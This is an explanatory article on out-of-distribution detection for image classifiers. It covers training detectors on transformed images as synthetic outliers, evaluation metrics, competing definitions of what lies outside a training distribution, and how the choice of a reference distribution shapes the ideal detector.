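# Making out-of-distribution training images by transformation, and why the outside of a data distribution has no single definition

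## Why detectors are trained on artificial outliers

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means identifying when an input to a machine-learning model is unlike the data the model learned from. If an image classifier trained only on cats and dogs receives a picture of a bicycle, it can only answer "cat" or "dog". A detector works alongside the classifier and flags the bicycle so that a person or a more cautious program can take over. Many detectors learn from examples of unfamiliar images. Real examples are hard to collect, so developers often make artificial ones by rotating, stretching, recolouring or otherwise altering the images they already have.

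Researchers treat the training images as a sample from a probability distribution p, called the training distribution. Under p, some images are likely, but most arrangements of pixels are almost impossible. An image is in-distribution (ID) if it could have come from p, and OOD if it counts as outside p. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a tabby on a sofa is ID and a bicycle is OOD. This is the everyday usage, and several stricter definitions of "outside" disagree about some images.

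Developers measure a classifier by its error rate on a test sample, which predicts its error rate on new images only if those images come from the same distribution. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) point out in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?* that, without further assumptions, a classifier's output on an out-of-distribution image can be arbitrarily bad. They gave pure noise to five well-known networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One network classified the noise as "chain-link fence" with 31% confidence, another as "poncho" with 32% and a third as "chain mail" with 29%.

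### Why a classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar image

A classifier with K classes computes one number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Logits of 8, 3 and 1 become 2,981, 20.1 and 2.7, so the top class gets a probability of 99.2%. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so logits of −2, −7 and −9 also give the top class 99.2%, even though all three might reflect very weak evidence. The probabilities of the K classes must also add up to 100%, so the classifier can't assign any probability to "none of these".

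The exponential adds to the problem by turning a small lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that had learned handwritten digits and found that its average confidence (the probability of the top class) was 91%.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common family of networks can become arbitrarily confident about inputs far from the training data. The units in these ReLU networks pass positive numbers on and replace negative numbers with zero. Each network therefore divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.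 Because the regions are convex and finite in number, a straight line outwards from the origin eventually enters one region and stays there. From that point each logit changes at a constant rate along the line. Except in rare cases, one class has the highest rate, so its lead grows without limit and its probability approaches 100%.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, but measurements on images also show high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues tested a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 60,000 colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels each, in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. Its mean confidence was 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on noise. A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative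 Neural Networks* (2023), proves that adding a suitably designed extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the data. This guarantee covers only distant inputs, while most of the images that cause problems in use are photographs much like the classifier's training images.

### Scores, thresholds and two measures

An OOD detector computes a score from an image and compares it with a threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the detector accepts the image as ID, and otherwise it flags the image as OOD. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the classifier's confidence as the score, and researchers still use this as the baseline for new methods. Other scores are based on the network's internal features, for instance on how far an image's features lie from those of the nearest class.

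Detectors are often evaluated by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector ranks a random out-of-distribution (OOD) image as more unusual than a random in-distribution (ID) image. Suppose three ID images have confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD images have scores of 0.7 and 0.4. Of the six possible ID-OOD pairs, the ID image has the higher confidence, as it should, in all but one (0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Random guessing gives 50% on average.

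AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a detector needs one to classify images. The true negative rate at 95% true positive rate, or TNR at 95% TPR, is the share of OOD images a detector flags when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. If it flags 60 of 100 OOD images, the TNR is 60%. Random guessing would give 5%. Some papers instead report the share of OOD images the detector accepts, here 40%, as the false positive rate, or FPR95.

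A detector can have a high AUROC and a low TNR. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, ran the confidence baseline on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with house numbers as the OOD images. The AUROC was 89.9%, but the TNR was only 32.5%, so the detector accepted about two in three house numbers. A minority of ID images with low confidence is enough to cause this, because accepting 95% of ID images means lowering the threshold until most of that minority passes.

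A score can be misleading as a probability and still rank images well. Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 77% on noise images, yet its AUROC against noise was 97% because its confidence was even higher on real CIFAR-10 images.

### Two ways to set up a test

In the one-class set-up, the tester picks one class of a dataset and calls it normal. In *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, Golan and El-Yaniv (2018) train a detector only on images from that class, such as the 5,000 training images of dogs in CIFAR-10. The detector then scores the whole test set, in which 1,000 images show dogs and 9,000 show something else. They repeat the experiment with each class in turn as normal. For CIFAR-100, they use its 20 broader groups of classes (superclasses) instead of its 100 classes. With only one class there is nothing to classify, so the detector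 can't use ordinary classifier confidence as a score, and the network has to learn from some other task.

In the other set-up, the outliers come from a different dataset. A classifier learns all ten classes of CIFAR-10, and the detector has to separate CIFAR-10 test images from, for example, house numbers or textures. *OpenOOD*, a collection of standard tests by Yang, Wang and colleagues, distinguishes near-OOD datasets, which differ mainly in what the images show, from far-OOD datasets, which also differ plainly in style. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it counts CIFAR-100 as near and handwritten digits as far. The two set-ups test rather different abilities. A detector that has to tell dogs from cats within one dataset has few clues apart from the animal, whereas two datasets may also differ in resolution, colour or framing.

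### Outlier exposure

A natural remedy for misplaced confidence is to train the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on some OOD images. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) named this method outlier exposure in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They take a trained classifier and train it for ten more passes through the data. Each step uses a batch of labelled ID images and a batch of outliers, which need no labels.

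For an ID image the program computes the usual cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. This is close to zero when the classifier is confidently right. An outlier has no correct class. The program therefore compares the classifier's prediction with the uniform distribution, in which every class has probability 1/K. It multiplies this second term by a weight λ, adds it to the first, and adjusts the network to reduce the total:

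loss = −log f_y(x) + λ · [−(1/K) · (log f_1(x′) + … + log f_K(x′))]

Here x is an ID image with label y, x′ is an outlier, and f_k is the probability that the classifier assigns to class k. The program averages each term over its batch. Suppose there are ten classes, and the classifier gives an outlier a 91% probability of being "frog" and 1% for each of the other classes. The expression in square brackets is then 4.15. If the classifier assigns 10% to every class, the expression falls to its minimum, 2.30. Training therefore pushes predictions on outliers towards equal probability for every class, which makes the maximum probability a better detector score.

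Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and drew their outliers for CIFAR from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge set of small pictures from the web. They then tested on kinds of OOD image that the classifier had not met in training. Average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100. (Their false positive rates are not comparable with those of most other papers. They treat OOD images as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. AUROC is the same either way.)

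### Why developers alter their own images

The loss does not specify where the outliers come from. Lee, Lee and colleagues had already used an equivalent loss in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017). They note that a developer usually does not know what inputs the classifier will receive, and that the space of possible OOD images is too large to cover. Shafaei and colleagues raise the same difficulty about adding a "None" class to a classifier. They ask whether "None" in a speech system would mean all other languages or all other conceivable sounds.

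A large collection of outliers can also be of little use. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave a CIFAR-100 classifier the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 as outliers, detection hardly improved on the baseline, which they attribute to a lack of variety. They also had to remove the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images before using it as a source of outliers. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes another problem with borrowed datasets. The detector tends to learn how the two datasets differ in appearance, which may not help it detect an unfamiliar object in a photograph of the familiar style.

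Altering the training images avoids much of this trouble. It requires almost no extra resources, it works where no suitable second dataset exists, and the altered image keeps many of the incidental traits of the original. A synthetic outlier is an artificial image that developers use in training as an example of OOD data.

Outliers close to the training data may also be more useful for training than distant ones. Lee and colleagues tested this idea on points in a plane, with two classes clustered near the centre. When they scattered 100 outliers over a square 100 units wide, the classifier remained overconfident in areas around the clusters. With the same number scattered over a square 40 units wide, it was confident only on the clusters, and its confidence was low even in the part of the larger square where no outliers had been placed. These points have only two dimensions, while a CIFAR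 image has 3,072, so the experiment is more an illustration than evidence.

Artificial outliers that are close to the training images do not always improve detection. Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to training images and used the results as outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and detected new OOD images no better than before.

### The two assumptions

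Training a detector on altered images as outliers assumes that those images are outside the training distribution. If they are not, the classifier learns to be unsure about images it should recognise. In *Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability*, Techapanurak, Dang and Okatani (2021) applied 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, noise and elastic warping, to CIFAR-100 images at five levels of severity, and used all the corrupted images as outliers. TNR at 95% TPR rose from 23.4% to 85.1%, but accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 images fell from 79.2% to 76.6%. They attribute the drop to the mildly corrupted images, which still belong to their original classes. This explanation is plausible, but the drop is weak evidence for it, because the same network lost about as much accuracy when its outliers were ordinary pictures from the web.

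The problem is easier to see when people can check the altered image by eye. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to replace cars and other familiar objects in street photographs with things like penguins. Sometimes the generator painted another car instead, and without a check that car would have been labelled "OOD" in the training data.

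The other assumption is that altered images can stand in for everything else outside the data distribution. A classifier may learn to be unsure only about the outliers it has seen. In 2017, Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as the outliers. Its true negative rate, the share of outliers it detected, rose from 13.7% to 99.8% on house numbers but fell from 13.6% to 9.9% on an unseen set of varied photographs. A house-number classifier trained with CIFAR-10 images as outliers detected the same unseen photographs perfectly. The difference may arise because CIFAR-10 is a broader sample of outliers than house numbers, although house numbers are also easier to tell apart from photographs of objects.

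Those outliers were real images, but the same thing happens with artificial ones. Hein and colleagues made half of their outliers by shuffling the pixels of training images and half from random noise, and blurred them all. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, this training raised AUROC against house numbers from 85.0% to 97.8%. Against CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those of CIFAR-10 but show different subjects, it fell from 85.6% to 85.0%.

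## What "outside the training distribution" can mean

Whether a rotated or warped image lies outside the training distribution depends on what "outside" means, and researchers use at least four definitions. An image may count as outside if the distribution never produces anything like it, if its probability density is low, if it differs from the images the distribution usually produces, or if it shows something the task does not cover.

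Definitions based on probability treat each image as a point in a space. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the space has 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel's red, green and blue values. The training distribution p spreads a total probability of 1 over this space. The density at a point is the probability per unit of volume around it, much as population density is the number of people per square kilometre. A region's probability is its average density times its volume, so a low-density region can hold most of the probability if it is big enough.

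### Outside the support

The support of p is the smallest closed region that holds all of its probability. Under the support reading, an image is OOD if it lies outside that region, which means p gives zero probability to some small neighbourhood around it. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, then 0.999 is ID and 1.2 is OOD. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a definition of this kind, in which OOD inputs are all possible inputs except the ID ones.

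If "outside" means outside the support, the region where the density is above zero, then it gives no useful answer for a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). A Gaussian's density falls quickly with distance from the mean but never reaches zero, so its support is the whole space and no point is outside it. For example, a draw from the standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1) exceeds 20 with a probability of about 3 in 10^89, but 20 is still in the support.

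A finite sample can't show where the support of a distribution ends. Suppose one source of photographs never produces an upside-down picture, and another produces one in every million. A sample of 50,000 images from the second source has a 95% chance (0.999999^50,000) of containing no upside-down pictures. The two training sets would then look alike, although only the second source has upside-down pictures in its support. A larger sample only moves the problem to rarer images. A claim about the support is therefore an assumption about how the data were produced.

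Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, think it reasonable to assume that CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers have separate supports, because nobody would expect a house number from the CIFAR-10 source even after infinitely many draws. The assumption matters because, as they prove, no detector can separate the two sources without error if OOD images fall inside the support of the training distribution p with any positive probability.

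Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, are sceptical of defining the outside of a distribution as everything beyond its support, the region where its density is positive. Adding even the faintest Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 or to the house-number dataset makes that dataset's density positive everywhere, so the two supports overlap. A change too small to see can therefore leave nothing outside the support, which is a serious weakness of this definition. The CIFAR-10 source still shouldn't be expected to produce house numbers, because the noise adds practically zero density there.

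### Below a density threshold

Under the density reading, the Gaussian does have an outside. A developer picks a threshold λ and counts an image as ID if p(x) > λ, so the ID region is a density level set. Le Lan and Dinh trace this approach to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. Developers often choose λ so that the level set holds a fixed share of the probability, such as 95%. For a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, a 95% share makes everything more than 1.96 from the mean OOD. It also makes 5% of the images drawn from p OOD by definition.

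Infinitely many other regions also hold 95% of the probability. One is the whole line except the stretch between −0.063 and 0.063, and choosing it would make the most ordinary values outliers. The level set is a better choice because it is the smallest region by volume that holds that much probability. But volume depends on how we choose to record the data.

House numbers are a hard case for this reading too. Developers don't know p, so they have to estimate it with a density model, a network that learns to assign a density to every image. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) discusses one such model, Glow. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow gives house numbers a higher density than its own training images, yet it never generates images that look like house numbers. A threshold low enough to accept the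 CIFAR-10 images would also accept most of the house numbers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimated density, while Nalisnick and colleagues suspect that high density is the wrong criterion.

### Outside the typical set

Their suspicion comes from the fact that, in a space with many dimensions, the point of highest density can be far from almost every sample. Suppose the centre of a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions represents a plain grey image. Each coordinate has an average square of 1, so a sample's squared distance from the centre averages 3,072, and its distance is about √3,072, or 55.4. About 95% of samples lie between 54.0 and 56.8 units from the centre. But the density at distance r is proportional to e^(−r²/2), so it is highest at the centre, where it is e^1,536 (about 10^667) times the density at 55.4 units.

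Samples almost never fall near the densest point because there is so little volume around it. Between 27.7 and 55.4 units from the centre, the density falls by a factor of about 10^500, but the volume of a thin shell around the centre grows by a factor of 2^3,071, or about 10^924, which more than offsets the fall. Under the density reading, the grey image is the most clearly ID image of all, although the distribution would practically never produce anything close to it. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a similar case for a density model trained on small pictures of clothes. An entirely black image had the highest density of all the images tested, but the model never generated such an image.

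The typical set is the region where samples actually fall. Its definition uses the entropy H, which is the average of −log p(x) over images from p:

x is typical if |−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

Under this reading, an image is OOD if its log density is too far above or below the average. For the standard Gaussian in d dimensions, an image at distance r from the mean is in distribution if ½ · |d − r²| ≤ ε, which describes a shell around the distance √d. The grey image, at r = 0, is OOD because its log density is 1,536 above the average.

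Information theory defines typical sets for long sequences of independent draws, using the average of −log p(x) over the sequence rather than its value for one draw. With enough draws, almost all the probability falls in the typical set. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore designed their test for batches of images, although a batch may contain just one. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) concluded that the idea had not yet worked for single images from general distributions. *SCOPED* (2025) still applies the definition to one image at a time and sets the threshold from ID data.

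Whether the grey image should count as an outlier is debatable. According to an essay from appliedAI TransferLab, a small ball around the centre is still more probable than a ball of the same size anywhere in the shell. In a large enough sample, images would therefore be most densely packed at the centre. The grey image seems unusual only because we compare a single point with a whole shell, which treats all images at the same distance from grey as alike. That may be a sensible notion of similarity, but it doesn't follow from the distribution itself.

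Zhang and colleagues also regard the typical set as an arbitrary choice among regions that hold most of the probability. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds that detectors can behave very differently depending on the notion of typicality they use.

### Outside the task

Many researchers mean something else by OOD: an image is outside if it shows something for which the classifier has no label. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) expresses this as a probability,

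P(y ∉ Y_in | x),

the chance that the true label y of image x is not among the training labels Y_in. For a cat-and-dog classifier, it is close to 1 for a clear photograph of a bicycle and might be 0.5 for a blurred animal that could be a dog or a fox. Only labels that someone could work out from the image alone count, so a photograph is not OOD merely because nobody recorded the dog's name.

This task reading relies on the distinction between semantic shift and covariate shift. A semantic shift changes what images show, for example by introducing a class that is absent from training. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, gives a strict version in which the training and test sets share no labels. A covariate shift changes how images look but not what they show. Formally, the distribution of images P(x) changes, but the probability of each label given the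 image, P(y | x), does not.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift as separate axes. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a system that was never trained on bicycles, and a night scene is a covariate shift for a system trained on daytime images. A drawing of a bicycle would be both for a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs. Li and colleagues count noise, cartoon versions and image transformations as covariate shifts, provided that the label still applies.

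In the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) recommend choosing which distribution matters based on the application. For most classifiers they choose the distribution of labels, so a familiar object in an unfamiliar style is ID. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a system may have to reject anything that deviates from its training data. A chest scan from another hospital's machine could therefore be ID for one system and OOD for another, even if both had learned from the same scans. Under their broader definition, which covers both cases, an image is OOD if the model cannot generalise to it or is not meant to.

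Content and appearance can also be hard to separate. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) assumes that semantic features s and covariate features c together determine an image, and that the label depends on s alone. It measures each shift as a distance, so an image can be slightly or very far outside. Which features are semantic depends on the dataset's labels. Snow and beaches are background in many datasets, and therefore covariate features, but they are semantic features in ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet that has labels for both.

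### How a change of scale moves the outliers

The density at a point depends on the scale used to record the data. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so high values are more common than low ones. The probability of a value below x is x², so the least dense 5% of the distribution lies below √0.05, or about 0.224. A 95% density threshold makes those values OOD.

Suppose we record y = x² instead. No information is lost, since a square root recovers x. The probability that y is below some value t is the probability that x is below √t, which is t. So y is uniform between 0 and 1, with density 1 throughout. The low-density region has disappeared, although the data are the same. The typical set doesn't single out any region either, because every point in this range has exactly the average log density and is therefore typical.

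Recording z = x⁴ makes the largest values of x the outliers and the smallest ID. The density of z is 1/(2√z), which is highest near zero, so the least dense 5% is now everything above z = 0.9025, which corresponds to x above 0.975.

Digital photography involves many changes of this kind. Image files usually store brightness on a curved scale, not in proportion to the amount of light. Le Lan and Dinh also mention sensors tuned for particular tasks and techniques that compress the range between dark and bright. Few of these choices are related to detecting outliers.

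### Le Lan and Dinh's argument

Le Lan and Dinh turn this observation into a general argument against defining outliers by density alone. It has five steps:

1. An image is a record of something, such as a dog. The camera, the lighting and the file format all affect the record, and other records could describe the same dog equally well.
2. A continuous, invertible re-description of the image keeps all the information, because anyone can undo it.
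3. Whether something is an outlier is a matter of the thing recorded, just as its class is. A perfect dog classifier still works after a re-description if it first undoes the change. With unlimited data and a perfect model, the verdict on an outlier should therefore survive any continuous invertible re-description. This is their principle.
4. Density does not survive. If f is the re-description, the change-of-variables formula gives the new density as p(x) divided by |det J(x)|, where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. The determinant measures how much f stretches the volume around x. For y = x² the stretch factor is 2x, and 2x divided by 2x is 1.
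5. The stretch can be almost anything. For any continuous score s that stays above some positive number, there is a re-description after which the density at every image equals its score. (They assume that p is positive throughout a convex region.) Changing a single coordinate is enough.

So the density and typicality readings both violate the principle, even if a developer knows p perfectly, because what counts as outside the distribution also depends on the description.

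Le Lan and Dinh prove that agreeing on a standard description of the data, such as one in which they always follow a standard Gaussian, does not determine which points are outliers. In two or more dimensions, for any two points, including an inlier and an outlier, some re-description leaves the overall distribution unchanged but swaps their densities. To construct it, they map the data to a uniform cube and twist a small region until the two points trade places. The twist preserves volume, so the cube stays uniform, and undoing the original mapping restores the original distribution.

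They also give the example of an artificial picture in which nearly all the pixels are close to black, about one in 1,000 is white, and about one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The near-black pixels are spread over 1,000 times as much colour space as the white ones, so both have a density of about 0.001. The dark grey has a density of 0.0001, so only the dark grey pixels count as outliers under the density and typicality readings, even though they are barely visible and the white pixels look like the obvious outliers to a human.

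The argument does not apply to the support and task readings. A continuous invertible change of representation maps the old distribution's support onto the new one's, and a dog remains a dog in any file format. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge a further limit: stored images take only finitely many values, each with its own probability, and renaming the values does not change those probabilities. They reply that a similar choice remains in deciding which inputs count as the same, and that the resulting probabilities depend on it.

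### Whether the principle asks too much

The third step has drawn the most criticism. According to appliedAI TransferLab, reviewers for the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected an earlier version of the paper mainly because they did not accept the principle. The essay agrees with the reviewers and uses a story about unlucky scientists to explain why.

The scientists want to measure the state of a new kind of particle, which is a number between 0 and 1. They know that the states are spread evenly except in one of, say, ten equal intervals, where particles are half as common. That interval is the anomalous region, and they have to find it. Their instrument can only show which of two particles has the higher state, so they record each particle's rank, the share of other particles below it. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whichever interval is sparse, so no amount of data can reveal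 that interval.

This failure is unsurprising for ranks, but the ranks are a continuous, invertible re-description of the states. A detector that obeys the principle must flag the same points in both descriptions, so it must also fail on the states, where a simple histogram would show the gap. In at least one of the ten possible cases, at most a fifth of the region it flags can lie in the sparse interval. In one dimension, such a detector amounts to a list of percentiles chosen before seeing any data.

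The objection succeeds against the principle as a rule for learning from ID data alone. It doesn't undermine the rest of Le Lan and Dinh's argument, because it also shows that the data cannot identify the outliers until someone adds an assumption about the scale. Le Lan and Dinh recommend that developers make this prior knowledge explicit. Developers can justify the description they use, or they can state how they expect outliers to be distributed and compare p with that reference distribution. The stretch factor cancels in that comparison.

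The TransferLab essay accepts much of this, including that the definition of the problem should not depend on the description, but it still allows detectors that do. It says a density threshold makes sense when outliers are rare, overlap little with normal data, and are not too concentrated in one place. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether it is acceptable to build the assumption into a familiar description, such as raw pixels. Pixels capture some similarity, because a slight change in brightness moves an image only slightly in pixel space. But they are a poor guide to content, since moving a dog a few pixels to the left can change thousands of values.

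*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) proposes a score that does not depend on how the image is described. The score uses the gradient of the log density with respect to the density model's parameters, which shows how the model would have to change to make the image more likely. Re-describing the image subtracts the logarithm of the stretch factor from the log density, but that term does not involve the parameters, so the gradient stays the same. The score still depends on the choice of density model.

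### Toy data without an agreed boundary

Even in two dimensions, people can disagree about which points are outside a distribution. *phepy* (Tyree, Rupp and colleagues, 2025) presents three toy datasets for comparing detectors, partly because it is often unclear which inputs in real datasets are OOD. In one of them, two groups of points are scattered along a line in a plane. Points well away from the line are plainly outside, but a point on the line in the gap between the groups is harder to classify. A density threshold could exclude it because no training data lie there, yet it fits perfectly if the line represents a rule that the data follow.

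Tyree and colleagues choose to count everything within two standard deviations of the line as ID, including the gap, and describe their reference detector as only one possible ideal. This choice affects the scores. A detector that measures distance from the best-fitting line has an AUROC of 100%, while the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbours, reaches only 82.7%. Part of the difference probably comes from the gap, where the local outlier factor is marked wrong for labelling points OOD, even though that would be correct under the density reading. The two-standard-deviation cut-off is also a choice. If the scatter across the line is Gaussian, about 5% of new points from the training source would count as OOD.

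Another dataset favours the support reading. Its points come from a ten-dimensional Gaussian, except that one coordinate always has the same value. All the data therefore lie in a slice with no volume, and p has no density in ten dimensions. The support is still well defined, and any point with a different value in that coordinate is outside it, however small the difference. Several standard detectors miss this simple rule, including the local outlier factor, whose AUROC of 55.8% is little better than guessing.

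### A dog upside down

Rotating a 32 by 32 pixel photograph of a dog by 180 degrees moves each pixel to the opposite position without changing its colour. If one in 10,000 photographs from the training source is upside down, and these are otherwise like the upright ones, the density at the rotated photograph is about one ten-thousandth of the density at the original. The natural logarithm of the density therefore falls by about 9.2.

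Under the support reading, the turned photograph is ID because the source produces such pictures. If the people who collected the data had removed every upside-down picture, the photograph would be OOD. The training images alone might not be enough to tell which is the case.

Whether turning a photograph makes it OOD by density depends on the photograph. A drop of 9.2 may not be enough, because ordinary images already differ widely in density. In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, the log density has a standard deviation of about 39. If photographs varied by the same amount, a threshold that accepts 95% of them would lie 64 below the average log density, and a photograph of average density would remain ID when turned. But if this photograph shows the dog in long grass and starts 60 below the average, turning it lowers it to about 69 below, which makes it OOD.

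The typical set has limits both above and below the average. With the same spread, a band of 77 on either side of the average holds 95% of photographs, and the dog in the grass is ID whichever way up it is. A dog in front of a blank wall might start 80 above the average, which is too dense to be typical. Turning it upside down would bring it to 71 above the average and make it ID, so by this measure the turned photograph is less unusual than the original.

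Under the task reading, the turned photograph is ID for a cat-and-dog classifier, because the right answer is still "dog" and the change is only a covariate shift. The same photograph would be OOD for a program with the two labels "upright" and "on its side", since neither label fits. Storing the colours on a different scale could reverse the density and typicality verdicts, but it would not change the task or support verdicts. If a developer uses the upside-down dog in the grass as a synthetic outlier for the cat-and-dog classifier, the label "OOD" is correct under the density reading and wrong under the other three.

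## Why choosing outliers means choosing a second distribution

A developer who has defined "outside" must still choose which outliers to train on. There are about 10^7,398 possible 32-by-32-pixel images, nearly all of them noise, and a training run might use 50,000. Any procedure for picking those 50,000 makes some images more likely than others. These probabilities form a second distribution, the reference distribution q. The definition of "outside" doesn't determine q, because it only sorts images into two sets. For example, someone who makes outliers by turning every dog photograph on its side has chosen a q that often produces sideways dogs and almost never produces bicycles.

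### The best possible classifier

Suppose a share π of the training examples comes from the training distribution p and the rest from q. A classifier outputs c(x), its estimate of the probability that image x is ID. Around x, ID examples occur in proportion to πp(x) and outliers in proportion to (1−π)q(x), so the expected cross-entropy loss at x is proportional to

−πp(x) · log c(x) − (1−π)q(x) · log(1 − c(x)).

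The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to c(x) is zero, which requires πp(x)/c(x) = (1−π)q(x)/(1−c(x)). Solving for c(x) gives the best possible output:

c*(x) = πp(x) / (πp(x) + (1−π)q(x))

This is Bayes' rule for the probability that x came from p. With π = 1/2, the classifier labels x as ID whenever p(x) is greater than q(x).

Changing q changes these verdicts even if p stays the same. Let p be a standard Gaussian in one dimension, with π = 1/2. If q is uniform between −10 and 10, its density is 0.05, and within that range the best classifier labels every value less than 2.04 from zero as ID. If q is instead a Gaussian with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the best classifier labels every value below 1.5 as ID. So 1.8 is ID under the uniform q and OOD under the Gaussian one. The value −5 is OOD under the uniform q, and p produces a value that far from zero less than once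 in a million draws. Under the Gaussian q, however, the best classifier gives −5 a probability of almost 1 of being ID, because p is about 300 million times as dense there as q.

The formula also gives no value in regions that neither distribution reaches, where p and q are both zero and the result is 0/0. Training includes no examples from these regions, so the classifier's output there depends on how the network extrapolates. If a developer trains on images of dogs and sideways dogs, an image of a bicycle could fall in such a region.

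*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that several detection methods for unlabelled data have the same optimum as this ID-against-outlier classifier. That optimum is the best possible detector if the outliers met in use also come from q; otherwise, the choice of q matters. The equivalence holds only in the limit, which training may approach very slowly, and the methods can behave differently before they reach it.

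Labelled data lead to a related result. Minimising the outlier exposure loss separately for each image gives

f_k(x) = r(x) · P(k | x) + (1 − r(x)) / K, where r(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + λq(x)).

Here P(k | x) is the probability of class k for an ID image that looks like x, and r(x) is the formula for c*(x) with π = 1/(1+λ). A weight of λ = 0.5 therefore has the same effect as making two-thirds of the examples ID. With ten classes, an image that clearly shows a frog but has r(x) = 0.5 gets a highest class probability of 0.5 + 0.05, or 55%. An image that is certainly ID but too blurred for more than 55% confidence in "frog" gets the same score, so the score mixes doubt about whether an image is ID with doubt about its class.

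### How a classifier recovers a density level set

A density threshold depends on a choice of q, even though only p appears in it, as Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) show in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*. They measure the density of the data relative to a reference distribution q, h(x) = p(x)/q(x), and call x anomalous if h(x) is at most a threshold ρ. Ordinary density is the special case in which q is uniform.

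They then turn the search for this level set into ordinary classification. The best classifier accepts x when c*(x) > 1/2, which means πp(x) > (1−π)q(x), or

p(x)/q(x) > (1−π)/π.

Setting π = 1/(1+ρ) makes the right-hand side equal to ρ, so the classifier accepts exactly the images whose relative density is above the threshold.

In the Gaussian example, with q uniform between −10 and 10, the level set that holds 95% of the probability ends at 1.96, where p has a density of 0.0584. Dividing by q's density of 0.05 gives ρ = 1.17, so π should be 0.46. The developer doesn't need to collect samples in that proportion and can instead average the loss separately over the ID examples and the outliers, then multiply the first average by 0.46 and the second by 0.54.

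Steinwart and colleagues prove that a classifier's error approaches the lowest possible value if and only if the region it accepts approaches the true level set. Their proof assumes that p has a density relative to q, and that the set where this density equals ρ has probability zero. They also prove that a suitably tuned support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, finds the level set given enough samples from both distributions.

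The result also lets a tester compare detectors without real anomalies. The tester measures the share of held-out ID examples that a detector rejects and the share of fresh draws from q that it accepts, then adds the two with the same weights. Steinwart and colleagues did this with a uniform q for 12 measurements of one computer's network traffic, recorded over 16 months. Their classifier did about as well as a mixture of Gaussians and, at nearly every threshold, much better than a single Gaussian or a support vector machine trained without outliers. But this comparison measures how well a detector finds the level set defined by q and ρ, not whether real intrusions lie outside that set.

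The theory gives some support to training on artificial outliers, but Steinwart and colleagues warn that other sampling schemes may work badly. If q consists of rotated photographs, the classifier recovers a level set of p/q, which contains the images that are sufficiently more common among the originals than among the rotated copies. These can be very different from the images that have high density under p.

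### What a uniform reference assumes

Choosing a uniform q means assuming that an outlier is equally likely to appear anywhere in the space. The space must also be bounded, because no distribution can be uniform over an infinite line. Steinwart and colleagues point out that many popular density-based methods, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates, rely implicitly on the uniform assumption.

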